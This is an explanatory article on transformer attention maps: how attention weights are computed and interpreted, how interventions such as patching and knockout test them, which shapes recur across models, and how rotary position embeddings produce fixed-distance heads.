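# What attention maps show about how language models move information between tokens

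## What is an attention map, and how is it read?

An attention map is a table of numbers from inside a language model, an AI system that predicts and writes text. For one small unit of the model and one piece of text, the table gives the share that each word or word fragment draws from each of the others. Researchers usually plot it as a heatmap, with bright cells for large shares, and use it to study how information moves between parts of a text. Almost all current language models contain such tables because they are transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

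### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or special markers, such as one that opens every text. It turns the token at each numbered position into a vector, which is a list of numbers (2,880 of them in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI), and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a small feed-forward network, which most papers call the MLP. Both parts read the vector and add their result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

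Attention is the only part of a transformer that carries information between positions, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. The MLP works on each position by itself. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the word "bank" to show why a model needs attention. The word's starting vector fits both a financial institution and a riverside, so the model can only settle the meaning by using other words in the text, such as "water", "mud" or "fish".

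Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head selects separately from the other positions and adds its output to the residual stream, so each has its own map for every input. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 36 layers with 64 heads each for the larger model. A single prompt therefore produces 2,304 maps, each with a million cells if the prompt is 1,000 tokens long. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer, whose six maps fit in one figure. Published figures for larger models show either a selection of maps or an average.

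### From vectors to weights

A head has three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, learned in training. Multiplying the residual-stream vector x at a position by each matrix gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. People often describe the query as a search request, the key as the label it is matched against, and the value as the content returned.

To calculate how strongly position i should draw on position j, the head takes the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. It then divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, to get the attention logit. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, a typical dot product is about 8 in size. Without the division, the next step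 would turn a gap of 8 between two logits into a ratio of almost 3,000 to 1 between their attention weights, so nearly all the weight would fall on one token. The researchers suspected that training would then stall because the gradients become extremely small. Dividing by √d brings the typical size back to 1.

Next comes the mask. In a model that writes text from left to right, the head replaces the logit of every later position with minus infinity. A function called the softmax then converts the logits at position i into weights: it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. If Q and K stack all the queries and keys as rows, the two formulas for a head are, leaving out the mask:

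A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

output_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

The table A is the attention map. The second formula adds up the values v_j of all positions, each scaled by its weight in row i.

Take the sentence "Birds sing at dawn", with one token per word, and suppose that at "dawn" a head has the logits 2, 1, 0 and 0 for the four tokens in order. Raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. Dividing by that total gives weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all four would leave the weights unchanged. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its weight by 2.72 relative to the others. A token with a logit of 0 still gets some weight, because only a logit of minus infinity gives a weight of exactly zero.

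Suppose also that each value has two numbers: (1, 0) for "Birds", (0, 2) for "sing", (1, 1) for "at" and (0, 1) for "dawn". The weighted sum is about (0.69, 0.61). "Birds" supplies most of the first number. "Sing" supplies most of the second because its value is larger, though it has only about a third of the weight of "Birds". A last matrix, W_O, converts the result to a vector the length of the residual stream, and the head adds that vector to the stream at the position of "dawn".

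### Rows, columns and the direction of movement

Filling in plausible weights for the other three tokens completes the map.

| Receiving position | Birds | sing | at | dawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| dawn | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| *Column total* | 2.61 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Each row is a position that the head is updating, and each column is a position that it reads from. Information moves from the column's token to the row's token. For example, the 0.61 in the bottom left corner is the share of the update at "dawn" that comes from the value at "Birds". A row shows where one position gets its information, and a column shows which positions use information from one token.

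Each row sums to 1, apart from rounding, because the softmax divides by the row's total, but column sums can vary. A high column total means that many positions put weight on the same token. Attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a very large share from many positions whatever the reason, are the extreme case. A left-to-right mask also favours early tokens in the column totals, because more positions can read them. With four tokens, a head that spread its weight evenly over everything it could read would give the first token a total of 2.08 and the last a total of 0.25. The top left entry is 1.00 because the first token can only read itself.

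The gpt-oss models are a current exception to the rule that each row sums to 1. Each head has a learned number that belongs to no token, and its exponential is added to the softmax total. OpenAI says this lets a head pay no attention to any token. If that number were 2 in the example, the total would rise from 12.11 to 19.50, and the weights at "dawn" would fall to 0.38, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.05, which sum to 0.62. The remaining 0.38 goes to the extra entry and adds nothing to the head's output, because, as *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) notes, that entry has no value vector.

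Axis labels can also mislead. A column labeled "sing" stands for the residual stream at that position, which in a deep layer already holds information that earlier heads brought in from other tokens. Papers also use terms differently. Beckmann and Queloz use "attention score" for the weight after the softmax, while Liang and Pan use it for the logit before the softmax. Geva and colleagues use "source" for the reading position in a link. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), a study of models that take in audio, uses it for the position the head reads from, which matches the direction in which information moves.

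The zeros in the upper right half of the table come from the mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. This is called causal attention, and its maps are always empty above the diagonal. "Causal" here refers to order, but when the same papers describe experiments, they often use the word to mean that a weight has a proven effect on the output. In non-causal attention, which many papers call bidirectional, a token can also draw on later ones, so any cell may hold a weight. The original transformer used non-causal attention in the part that read the source sentence and causal attention in the part that wrote the translation. Other masks limit distance. Layers in the gpt-oss models alternate between full attention and a window of 128 tokens, and the blank areas far from the diagonal in a windowed layer come from the model's design, not from anything it learned.

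### Where a head reads and what it writes

The calculation splits into two halves. Queries and keys determine where a head reads. Values and the output matrix determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues made this division the basis of their analysis, and it follows from the algebra. Since v_j = W_V x_j, the full contribution of a head at position i is

Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V x_j)

An attention head applies the same fixed transformation, W_O W_V, to each token's vector, whichever position attends to it, and then scales the result by the weight A_ij. The attention map shows only A, not W_O W_V. To justify treating the two separately, Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, saves all its attention maps, and runs it again with those maps held fixed. In the simplified models they study, which have no MLPs, the second run is a linear function of the input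 tokens, so the only remaining question is what each head copies and in what form.

The split also makes one kind of error almost unavoidable, and Elhage and colleagues often saw it in one-layer models. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At both "in" and "at", its query matches the key of "keep", and the value of "keep" raises the probability of "mind" and of "bay". Because that value is the same whether the head attends from "in" or from "at", the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

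*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's query, key and value matrices into small pieces and traces which of them matter for a given prediction. In one trace, two key pieces in an early layer and eight value pieces matter at an opening angle bracket, all of which an attention map would show as a single bright cell. Together, the key pieces indicate that the layer reads the bracket partly through a general behaviour of reading the previous token and partly through one that moves information at formatting boundaries. Two of the value pieces also appear at a comma and seem to concern delimiters in general.

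A plain dot product of a query and a key doesn't reflect how far apart the two tokens are. Most current models add position to the queries and keys with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a given query and key, the dot product after rotation depends only on the difference between the two tokens' positions, so tokens at positions 10 and 7 get the same logit as tokens at positions 110 and 107.

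### Interventions

An attention map shows the weights that a head used, but not what the model would have produced with other weights. To find that out, researchers change something inside the model as it runs and compare the outputs. Such a change is called an intervention, and three kinds recur in work on attention.

The simplest method, called zero ablation, is to set a component's output to zero. If the model's answer gets worse, the component probably mattered. But later layers may never receive a zero output in normal operation, so part of the damage can come from the unusual input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, warns of noisy results for this reason. Many researchers therefore use the component's average output instead, which is called mean ablation.

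Activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with one from another prompt, is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one vector with the corresponding saved one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that vector carries information about the landmark. Everything the prompts share, such as the language and the fact that a place name should follow, stays constant and so doesn't affect the comparison.

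Putting a vector from a working prompt into a spoiled one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If an answer needs two components together, restoring only one has no effect, but spoiling either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough alone, spoiling one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda give a real example of this redundancy in backup heads, which take over part of a task when an intervention disables the head that normally performs it. In one study they cite, backup heads compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so deleting a single head can make it look much less important than it is.

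The third kind, attention knockout, changes the map itself. To stop position i from reading position j, the researcher sets the logit for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax, just as the causal mask does. In the example sentence, blocking "dawn" from reading "Birds" leaves the logits 1, 0 and 0, and the weights become 0, 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Because the row still sums to 1, a knockout removes one token's contribution and enlarges all the others, and some of the change in output may come from the enlargement.

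Geva and colleagues introduced the method to find out how a model completes factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They blocked the last position from reading the subject's tokens in every head of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2, or five in GPT-J. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. They blocked several layers at once because, according to *VLA-Trace* (2026), information can get around a single blocked layer through the residual stream. Information can also travel through a third token, so *Direct or Mediated?* blocks three links in separate runs: audio to answer, audio to text prompt, and text prompt to answer.

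Deleting a head and blocking a link test different things. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) examine a non-causal classifier that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model followed the name in 67 percent of cases. Blocking the link from each option's marker token to its name, in all heads of four middle layers, reduced this to 16 percent and left accuracy on the original questions at 90 percent. Replacing the output of any one head with its average changed the rate by less than 9 points. The model needed the link to follow the names, but dozens of heads shared in carrying it.

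Liang and Pan started from the attention maps of their six-map transformer and used patching and knockout together. The model receives three numbers. It multiplies the first two and adds one, then multiplies the result by the third and adds one again, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. Before answering, it passes through six "thought" positions that hold vectors instead of words. In several heads, the answer position gave a large weight to the third number, which suggested that this number reaches the answer directly. The patching results supported this. When they altered the third number, restoring the original vectors at the thought positions recovered none of the lost accuracy, while restoring the vector at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it.

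The intermediate result took another route. Blocking the answer position from attending to the thoughts and the markers around them reduced accuracy from 100 to 3.8 percent. Reopening only the link to the second thought restored it to 97 percent, and reopening only the link to the fifth restored it to 47 percent. Yet replacing the fifth thought with a vector from a prompt with a different intermediate result changed the answer to the other prompt's in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for the first thought. This is probably because a swap at the fifth thought leaves the correct number readable at the earlier ones, while a swap at the first also alters the thoughts that the model computes from it.

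## Which shapes recur in attention maps?

Most attention maps show one of a few shapes or a mixture of them. The table lists six shapes and how information would be moving in each case if the attention weights were an exact record of what moved.

| Shape | Where the weight falls | Movement at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Column | Many positions attend to the same token | The head broadcasts one token's value to many positions |
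| Diagonal | Each position attends to the token a fixed distance away | Every token's value shifts by the same number of places |
| Local band | Each position attends to several close neighbours | Neighbouring tokens mix |
| Block | Positions in a segment attend to all of that segment | Information spreads within a sentence or passage but doesn't cross its boundary |
| Diffuse row | A position attends thinly to everything it can read | The position receives an average of the text |
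| Scattered cells | Particular pairs of tokens, which change with the text | Information moves along single links, such as from a verb to its object |

Scattered cells in an attention map depend on what both tokens are, unlike diagonals and bands, which depend on the distance between tokens. In an example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online research journal, the tokenizer splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776". An early head attends from "776" back to "1", which produces a cell that appears only when the text contains such a year.

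Diffuse rows are easy to overlook on a heatmap. A head that spreads its weight evenly at position 100 gives each token 0.01, so the row looks blank. *The geometry of BERT* (2025) uses the term "maximal entropy pattern" for a map in which every row is diffuse. Entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread.

### Surveys of BERT and GPT-2

The first large surveys were of BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in hidden words and uses non-causal attention. Its smaller version has 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted its maps into five types: vertical, diagonal, vertical plus diagonal, block, and heterogeneous, which covered everything else. They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier on them. The classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.86 out of 1.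 They then ran the classifier on maps from up to 1,000 examples from each of several language tasks.

The share of heterogeneous maps ranged from 32 percent on a paraphrase task to 61 percent on a task about duplicate questions. Kovaleva and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits on the share of heads that could capture structure beyond neighbouring words and separators, because a map without a clear shape may not follow grammar or meaning either. The columns in the maps fell almost entirely on the marker that opens BERT's input and the separator tokens that close each segment, although the researchers had expected some to fall on words that mattered for a task, such as nouns or negations.

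Other researchers found the same types, but the share of each type depends on what is measured. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) traced each head's input vectors back to the original words. Blocks stayed visible, but columns and diagonals faded because vectors in deeper layers already mix information from several words. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated the classification after removing the part of the weights that cancels out when a head adds up its values, and found fewer columns and more blocks. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), the heads that most consistently survived pruning had more block and column maps than BERT's heads in general, so an irregular map is not a sign that a head is important.

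*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured some of these shapes in BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half their weight on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Some heads in the lower layers rarely gave any word more than 10 percent of their weight, so their output was close to an average of the whole passage.

They then tested whether scattered cells follow grammar. For each word, they found the other word that a head weighted most and checked whether the two were grammatically related. Many related words are close together, so they compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at whichever fixed distance works best. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

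| Relation | Best single head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition to its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies ("stone wall") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The head for direct objects does far better than any rule that picks a word at a fixed distance. The head for noun modifiers does no better than a rule that picks the next word, so its 70 percent accuracy alone doesn't show knowledge of grammar. No single head follows grammar as a whole. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the maps of all 144 heads together with standard word vectors, it found the governing word for 77 percent of words, well above the result for the same classifier on a BERT with mostly random weights. One head also linked mentions of the same person or thing,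 choosing a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a simple set of rules.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied GPT-2 small, which also has 144 heads but uses causal attention. On average, 57 percent of the attention weight went to the first token of a sentence, and for some heads the figure exceeded 97 percent. They considered this weight uninformative and excluded it from the rest of their analysis.

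Heads that respond to position can be separated from heads that respond to content by calculating each head's average weight for every pair of positions and measuring how far individual sentences depart from it. A variability of 0 means that the map is the same for every sentence, and 1 is the maximum. The least variable head, in layer 4, scored 0.004 and attended to the previous token. It also agreed with grammatical relations more than any other head, at 42 percent, because a word in the texts had a 42 percent chance of being grammatically linked to the word before it. A highly variable head in layer 5 attended to individual words in repeated phrases, on average 14.2 tokens back in sentences that averaged 27.7 tokens.

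Vig and Belinkov plotted attention as lines between two copies of the text. In their miniature plots, heads that attend to the current token appear as horizontal stripes and heads that attend to the first token as triangles. On a heatmap, the first pattern would appear as the main diagonal and the second as a column.

### Computing only the columns and diagonals

The shapes became useful in practice when prompts grew to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Before a model writes its first word, it must process the whole prompt, a stage called pre-filling. Each map's size grows with the square of the prompt's length. *MInference 1.0* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters needed 30 minutes to pre-fill a million tokens on one A100 graphics processor. Most of that work produces weights close to zero. In one map of 128,000 tokens, the 4,000 strongest columns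 held 96.8 percent of the weight. The same columns held only 83.7 percent on a different prompt, so a model can't use the same list of columns for every prompt.

Jiang and colleagues sorted attention heads into three types. In an A-shape head, the weight falls on the first tokens and a band of nearby tokens. In a vertical-slash head, it falls on columns and diagonals whose positions vary with the prompt. In a block-sparse head, it falls on scattered clusters. They assigned each head a type in advance by checking which pattern best reproduced the head's output on a reference example.

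For a vertical-slash head, the method first computes full rows for only the last 64 positions of a new prompt. It adds up the weights in each column and along each diagonal of this strip. In the rest of the map, it computes only the cells on the lines with the highest totals. The method assumes that a line visible near the bottom of the map runs all the way through it, so it would miss a column that mattered only in the middle of the prompt. For a block-sparse head, the method averages queries and keys in groups of 64, compares the averages, and computes the blocks that match best.

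The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on InfiniteBench, a set of ten tasks averaging about 214,000 tokens in length. In the retrieval task, the model must look up a value by its key in a long list.

| Cells computed in pre-filling | Average score | Retrieval by key |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38.2 | 14.4 |
| Best of the three types for each head | 38.8 | 12.8 |
| Columns and diagonals only | 37.1 | 5.0 |
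| Three types, with the same cells for every prompt | 31.9 | 0.2 |
| First tokens and local band only | 23.8 | 0.8 |
| Blocks only | 18.7 | 0.0 |

This intervention changes every head at once and gives stronger evidence than a heatmap. Removing nearly all attention outside the main columns and diagonals while the model processed these prompts lowered its score by about one point on average. The full method pre-filled a million tokens in 3 minutes instead of 30.

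The result doesn't show that the model works by position alone. The positions of the lines have to change with the prompt, and accuracy on retrieval by key falls almost to zero when they don't. When the method selects a column because of a word in the prompt, it is responding to content. The masks also require roughly as much computation as 5,000 cells per row, and so many lines will cross a good number of scattered cells as well. The drop from 14.4 to 5.0 suggests that the masks still miss some links that matter for precise lookup. Jiang and colleagues used the masks only in pre-filling, so once the model began to write, each new token could attend to the whole prompt.

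Which shapes are useful also depends on the input. *MMInference* (2025), a follow-up for models that take in images as well as text, adds a grid pattern to the columns and diagonals.

### Automated surveys

Sorting maps by eye limits a survey to a few hundred examples and to shapes that someone has already noticed. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* instead computes a list of numerical features for each map, using several models and varied prompts, and reduces these features to a few dimensions. Each head then appears as a cloud of points, one for each of its maps. The cloud shows how a head's maps vary with the text, which a single average map would hide. The distances between clouds determine where each head sits on a chart, so a researcher who finds one interesting head can look up its neighbours, including heads in other models. The features are still designed by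 hand, so two heads that differ only in ways no feature measures will end up close together.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applied the same kind of clustering to 102 heads that help ESM-C, a model of protein sequences, detect repeated stretches. Of these, 62 attend at fixed distances, 28 favour particular amino acids and so produce columns, and 12 link matching positions in two copies of a repeat, producing short diagonals. The researchers chose three clusters because that number gave the most interpretable result, so the number of types is partly their decision.

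Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, used a second neural network, AP-MAE, to choose the features. AP-MAE treats an attention map as a black-and-white picture. It divides a map of 256 by 256 tokens into square patches, hides half of them, and learns to fill them in. They trained it on 72 million maps from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, as those models completed Java files. They first had to take the logarithm of the weights, because otherwise a few very large weights dominated and the reconstructed patches were corrupted. A network trained on the maps of one StarCoder2 model also reconstructed those of the other two, with somewhat larger errors.

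Katzy and colleagues then used the network's internal summary of each map to group each head's maps separately. Each head had about 110,000 maps, from ten completion tasks and one control with random tokens. The groups included the familiar diagonals and columns, and also square structures crossed by bright diagonals, which they believe nobody had described before. The squares did not appear in the random-token maps they inspected. They suggest that the squares may therefore indicate meaningful computation, though the squares could also reflect the repetitive layout of Java code, which random tokens lack.

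The shapes carry some information about whether the model's answer is correct, but the signal is mostly weak. A classifier was trained to predict whether StarCoder2's next token would be correct, using only the group that each head's map fell into. Its accuracy was between 55 and 60 percent for variable names, strings and true-or-false values, and just over 70 percent for line endings in the largest model. Guessing would score 50 percent, because half of the samples were correct completions and half were wrong. A harder test would compare the classifier with the probability that StarCoder2 gives the token, which also tends to be higher when the token is correct.

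Katzy and colleagues also used the classifier to find the heads it relied on most, then set those heads' outputs to zero on 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. The best result, a net gain of 271 correct completions for line endings in the largest model, is the source of their headline improvement of 13.6 percent. For strings, the best gain was 112. Removing more heads eventually made every completion wrong. In the smallest model, performance on line endings collapsed after they removed 200 to 400 of its 720 heads, depending on which group of heads they chose. Removing heads at random caused a gradual decline instead.

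The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because a model that is usually right has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to lose than in this evenly divided sample. The results also show little about what the heads do, since removing a few heads helped whether the classifier had associated them with correct or wrong completions. AP-MAE can narrow down which heads to study, but finding out their function takes other experiments.

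### Predictable and unpredictable patterns

*Why Attention Patterns Exist* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation, called TAPPA, for why the same formula produces such different maps. As a model generates text, the keys of earlier tokens stay fixed, so the rows of the map differ because the query changes and because RoPE applies a different rotation as distances grow. Yang and colleagues therefore measure how similar successive queries in a head are. If the queries barely change, the bright cells should stay in place or move smoothly, which makes the pattern predictable, but if the queries change a lot, the bright cells can jump around, as in heads that search a long text for a relevant fact.

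They derive conditions for several predictable shapes:

- Columns, which they call re-access patterns, appear when successive queries are similar and the largest contribution to the logit comes from a pair of numbers that RoPE rotates slowly. Moving one row down then hardly changes the logit of a given token.
- Diagonals, or sequential patterns, appear when neighbouring keys are similar as well. Moving one row down and one column right keeps the distance the same, so if queries and keys each change by at most ε, the logit changes by at most a constant times ε.
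- Parallel diagonals appear when a quickly rotating pair dominates. Their spacing is the number of tokens that the pair needs for a full turn.
- Seasonal patterns repeat at a regular interval because the text does, as with consecutive lines of similar code. They are clearest when the interval also fits the rotation.

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction about spacing by editing a head of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The head had one diagonal, and the dominant pair in its keys turned once every 2.4 million tokens or so. They moved the large values to faster pairs, which by their formula turn once every 10 or 18 tokens. Parallel diagonals then appeared.

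The general claim about similar queries has weaker support. Yang and colleagues say a pattern is predictable only if queries are highly similar, but in their own seasonal case successive queries may differ widely. Their proof is also about logits, which can all rise by the same amount without changing the attention map.

Practical tests give the measure some more support. Yang and colleagues used it to decide how much memory each layer of Llama 3.1 should get for stored keys and values. At the tightest memory limit, the model averaged 47.21 on a set of long-text tasks, compared with 47.19 for the best existing method and 49.06 with unlimited memory. The measure helped more when they used it to choose which layers to delete. With 28 percent of the model removed, average accuracy on four tasks was 59.1 percent, compared with 53.5 percent for an existing method. For Qwen2.5 with 39 percent removed,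 the gain was only 0.4 points. These tests show that layers with similar queries are often dispensable, which fits the theory but doesn't establish why the shapes arise.

### A shape that comes from the input

Some shapes reflect how the prompt is written. In *SLASH the Sink*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of graphs, which are sets of numbered points joined by links. A prompt might list the links as (0,1) (0,3) (2,3). In certain heads in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, tokens attended strongly to the first token and otherwise mainly to earlier tokens from links with the same first number. When the prompt lists such links together, each group forms a triangle below the map's main diagonal, and the row of triangles looks like the teeth of a saw. Points with more links produce larger teeth.

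The sawtooth supports the claim that these heads group links by their first number, which is narrower than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the models rebuild the graph internally. The first number is already in the text, and the grouped list puts matching links side by side. The pattern they looked for marks only tokens with the same starting point, so it can't show whether a head follows a path from one link to the next.

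They also tried to strengthen the pattern by moving some of the weight on the first token to all the others. Doing this in every head of the layers that contained sawtooth heads raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on nine graph tasks from 17.4 to 36.7 percent. On one of these tasks, detecting whether a graph contains a closed loop, accuracy rose from 39.5 to 90.5 percent. When they changed only the sawtooth heads, it fell to 14.3 percent, so strengthening the visible pattern alone can't explain the improvement.

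## Why do some heads attend at a fixed distance?

A head with a diagonal line in its map attends the same distance back at every position, regardless of the words there. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such heads slash-dominant and traces the lines to RoPE, which makes the match between a query and a key depend on the distance between them. In causal models these heads can only attend to earlier tokens, while non-causal attention also lets them attend to later ones.

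### Measuring a diagonal

The average slash score is the mean attention weight along one diagonal. For a prompt of N tokens and a distance of Δ, it is

(1/(N − Δ)) Σ A_{i, i−Δ}, with i running from Δ + 1 to N

Cheng and colleagues average this over many prompts and count a head as slash-dominant at distance Δ if the result is at least 0.1.

The threshold of 0.1 only makes sense for long prompts. In the four-token map of "Birds sing at dawn", the weights at distance 1 are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.08, which average to a score of 0.28. That is well above the threshold, but a head that spread its weight evenly over those four tokens would score 0.36. Over 6,000 tokens, an even spread would score only about 0.001, so a score of 0.1 is more than 70 times as high.

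Cheng and colleagues tested three open models, Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a set of long-text tasks. They cut each prompt to 6,000 tokens and left out positions 1 to 4, because the first few tokens often receive very large weights. All three models had slash-dominant heads at every distance from 0 to 4. For Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 respectively, they listed 39, 50 and 86 heads at distance 1, and one, one and three at distance 4.

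They then repeated the measurement on 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens drawn at random from each model's vocabulary. For each distance, the table gives the scores of the head that scored highest on ordinary text, first on ordinary text and then on random tokens.

| Model | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.10 / 0.07 |
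| Llama 3 | 0.56 / 0.66 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.30 / 0.33 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.17 / 0.21 |

Random tokens have no grammar or topic, so a diagonal that appears on them can't depend on either. Of the 38 scores that Cheng and colleagues report for the strongest heads, 33 stayed at 0.1 or above on random tokens, and the five that fell below were all at distances 3 and 4. However, one previous-token head in Llama 3 scored 0.33 on ordinary text and 0.75 on random tokens, so real words evidently draw much of its attention away from the diagonal.

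A threshold of 0.1 is also lenient, since 90 percent of the weight can lie elsewhere. *WavePrune* (2026) is stricter and requires nearly every position to put nearly all its weight on the token at distance Δ. If "nearly" means 90 percent in both cases, the average score must be at least 0.81. The best previous-token heads in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 score 0.56 and 0.70 on ordinary text, so neither would qualify.

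At distance 0, a head attends only to the token it is updating, so it moves no information between positions. Five of the listed heads, in Gemma and Qwen2.5, score 1.00 at this distance and may be effectively inactive.

### How RoPE produces a peak

According to Yang and colleagues, a diagonal appears only if queries and keys change little from token to token. Cheng and colleagues measured how much the queries and keys vary before RoPE rotates them. They calculated the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along a single direction, which is 1 if all the vectors are multiples of one vector.

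In Qwen2.5's strongest previous-token head, the share is 0.96 for the queries and 0.71 for the keys, but only 0.24 for the residual-stream vectors from which the head computes them. In each of the three models, the average share over slash-dominant heads exceeded 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both. The lengths of the vectors varied by only 12 percent or less on average.

The cause of this similarity differs between models, at least in the first layer, where Cheng and colleagues could study it directly. Qwen2.5 adds a learned bias, a constant, to every query and key, and in these heads it is large enough to dominate them. In Gemma and Llama 3, the starting vectors of all tokens make a similar angle with a common axis, so they lie roughly on a cone. The head's matrices keep mainly the part along that axis, which the tokens share, and lose most of what distinguishes them. The alignment is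 close in Gemma and looser in Llama 3.

With queries and keys nearly constant, RoPE accounts for most of the difference between logits. Suppose that the angle between the l-th pair of numbers in the query and the l-th pair in the key is φ_l before rotation. RoPE rotates the query's pair by iθ_l and the key's by jθ_l, where θ_l is the pair's frequency, or the angle it turns per token. The angle between them becomes θ_l(i − j) + φ_l. The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so adding up all the pairs gives

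logit(i, j) = Σ_l a_l cos(θ_l(i − j) + φ_l)

The amplitude a_l is the product of the two lengths, divided by √d. If every token has the same query and the same key, a_l and φ_l are the same for every pair of tokens, and the logit depends only on the distance i − j. All the cells on one diagonal then have the same logit, and the brightest diagonal is the one where the sum of the cosines is largest.

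For example, a head might have two pairs, one turning by 1 radian per token and the other by 0.1. Both have an amplitude of 4, and their phases φ_l are −1 and −0.1, so both cosines reach their maximum at distance 1. The weights in the table are for a position that can read exactly ten tokens.

| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6.14 | 8.00 | 6.14 | 2.26 | −0.14 | 1.07 | 4.64 | 7.14 | 6.07 | 2.20 |
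| Weight | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The map would have a bright line at distance 1 and a fainter one at distance 7. The faster pair takes about 6.3 tokens for a full turn, so it is nearly back at its maximum at distance 7, while the slower pair has moved only a little. The parallel diagonals that Yang and colleagues describe arise in this way. A third pair with an amplitude of 4, turning by 0.5 radians per token and also peaking at distance 1, would raise the logit at distance 1 to 12 and lower the logit at distance 7 to 3.18. In a longer text, the next line would appear around distances 13 and 14, with about 4 percent as much weight as distance 1 gets. Heads in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have 64 pairs, which can reinforce each other at one distance and largely cancel at others.

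Near-constant queries and keys don't guarantee a sharp diagonal. *TriAttention* (2026) derives the same sum of cosines by replacing a head's queries and keys with their averages, and notes that some averages favour near tokens and others distant ones. According to *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026), tight clusters of queries and keys are common in Llama 3. Slash-dominant heads differ from other heads because the amplitudes and phases of their cosines combine to give a narrow peak.

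The formula is also only an approximation, because it requires constant queries and keys, and the measurements show that one of the two can vary a good deal. Even when the share is 0.96, the part of the queries outside the main direction is typically about a fifth as long as the part along it, so queries can still differ between tokens. A small difference in logits can shift a lot of attention weight, which may be why real text weakens some of the diagonals.

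### Which frequencies matter

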